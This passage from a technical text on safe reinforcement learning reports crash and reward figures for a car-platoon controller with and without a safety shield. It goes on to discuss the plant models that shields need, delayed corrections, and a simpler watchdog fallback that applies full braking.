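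| Cars | Crashes without a shield | Average reward without a shield | Average reward with a shield |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 703 | 747 | 915 |
| 4 | 13 | 1,070 | 685 |
| 6 | 0 | 638 | 617 |
| 8 | 85 | 477 | 495 |
| 10 | 983 | 170 | 608 |

There were no crashes with the shield. Bloem and colleagues give the number of runs as 1,000 in one place and 10,000 in another, but their average running times fit only 1,000. The shield reduced the reward for four cars because it prevents even unlikely crashes. The leader accelerated at random, so it rarely braked hard for long, and the unshielded controller took advantage of this. For every number of cars, using the shield during training as well gave lower rewards than adding it only after training.

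This shield has to detect dangerous distances and speeds, so its model includes the plant. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* names the need for such a model as the main drawback of the approach. Here, having only three accelerations, which change at whole time units, helps keep the model simple. The shield's corrections can also arrive late. *You May Delay, but Time Will Not* (2025) studies timed games in which every action takes effect some time after the controller schedules it.

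A watchdog is a simpler shield that needs no model of the plant. In our example, it could apply full braking whenever no command has arrived by c = 80. The delay bound would then hold even if the network occasionally took more than 60 ms, which is useful because engineers often know computing times only from measurements. The plant analysis would have to show that the fallback is safe. It is safe for the braking car, since full braking never shortens the gap below the braking distance. The watchdog should run on separate hardware, because a stopped processor can't report that it is late.
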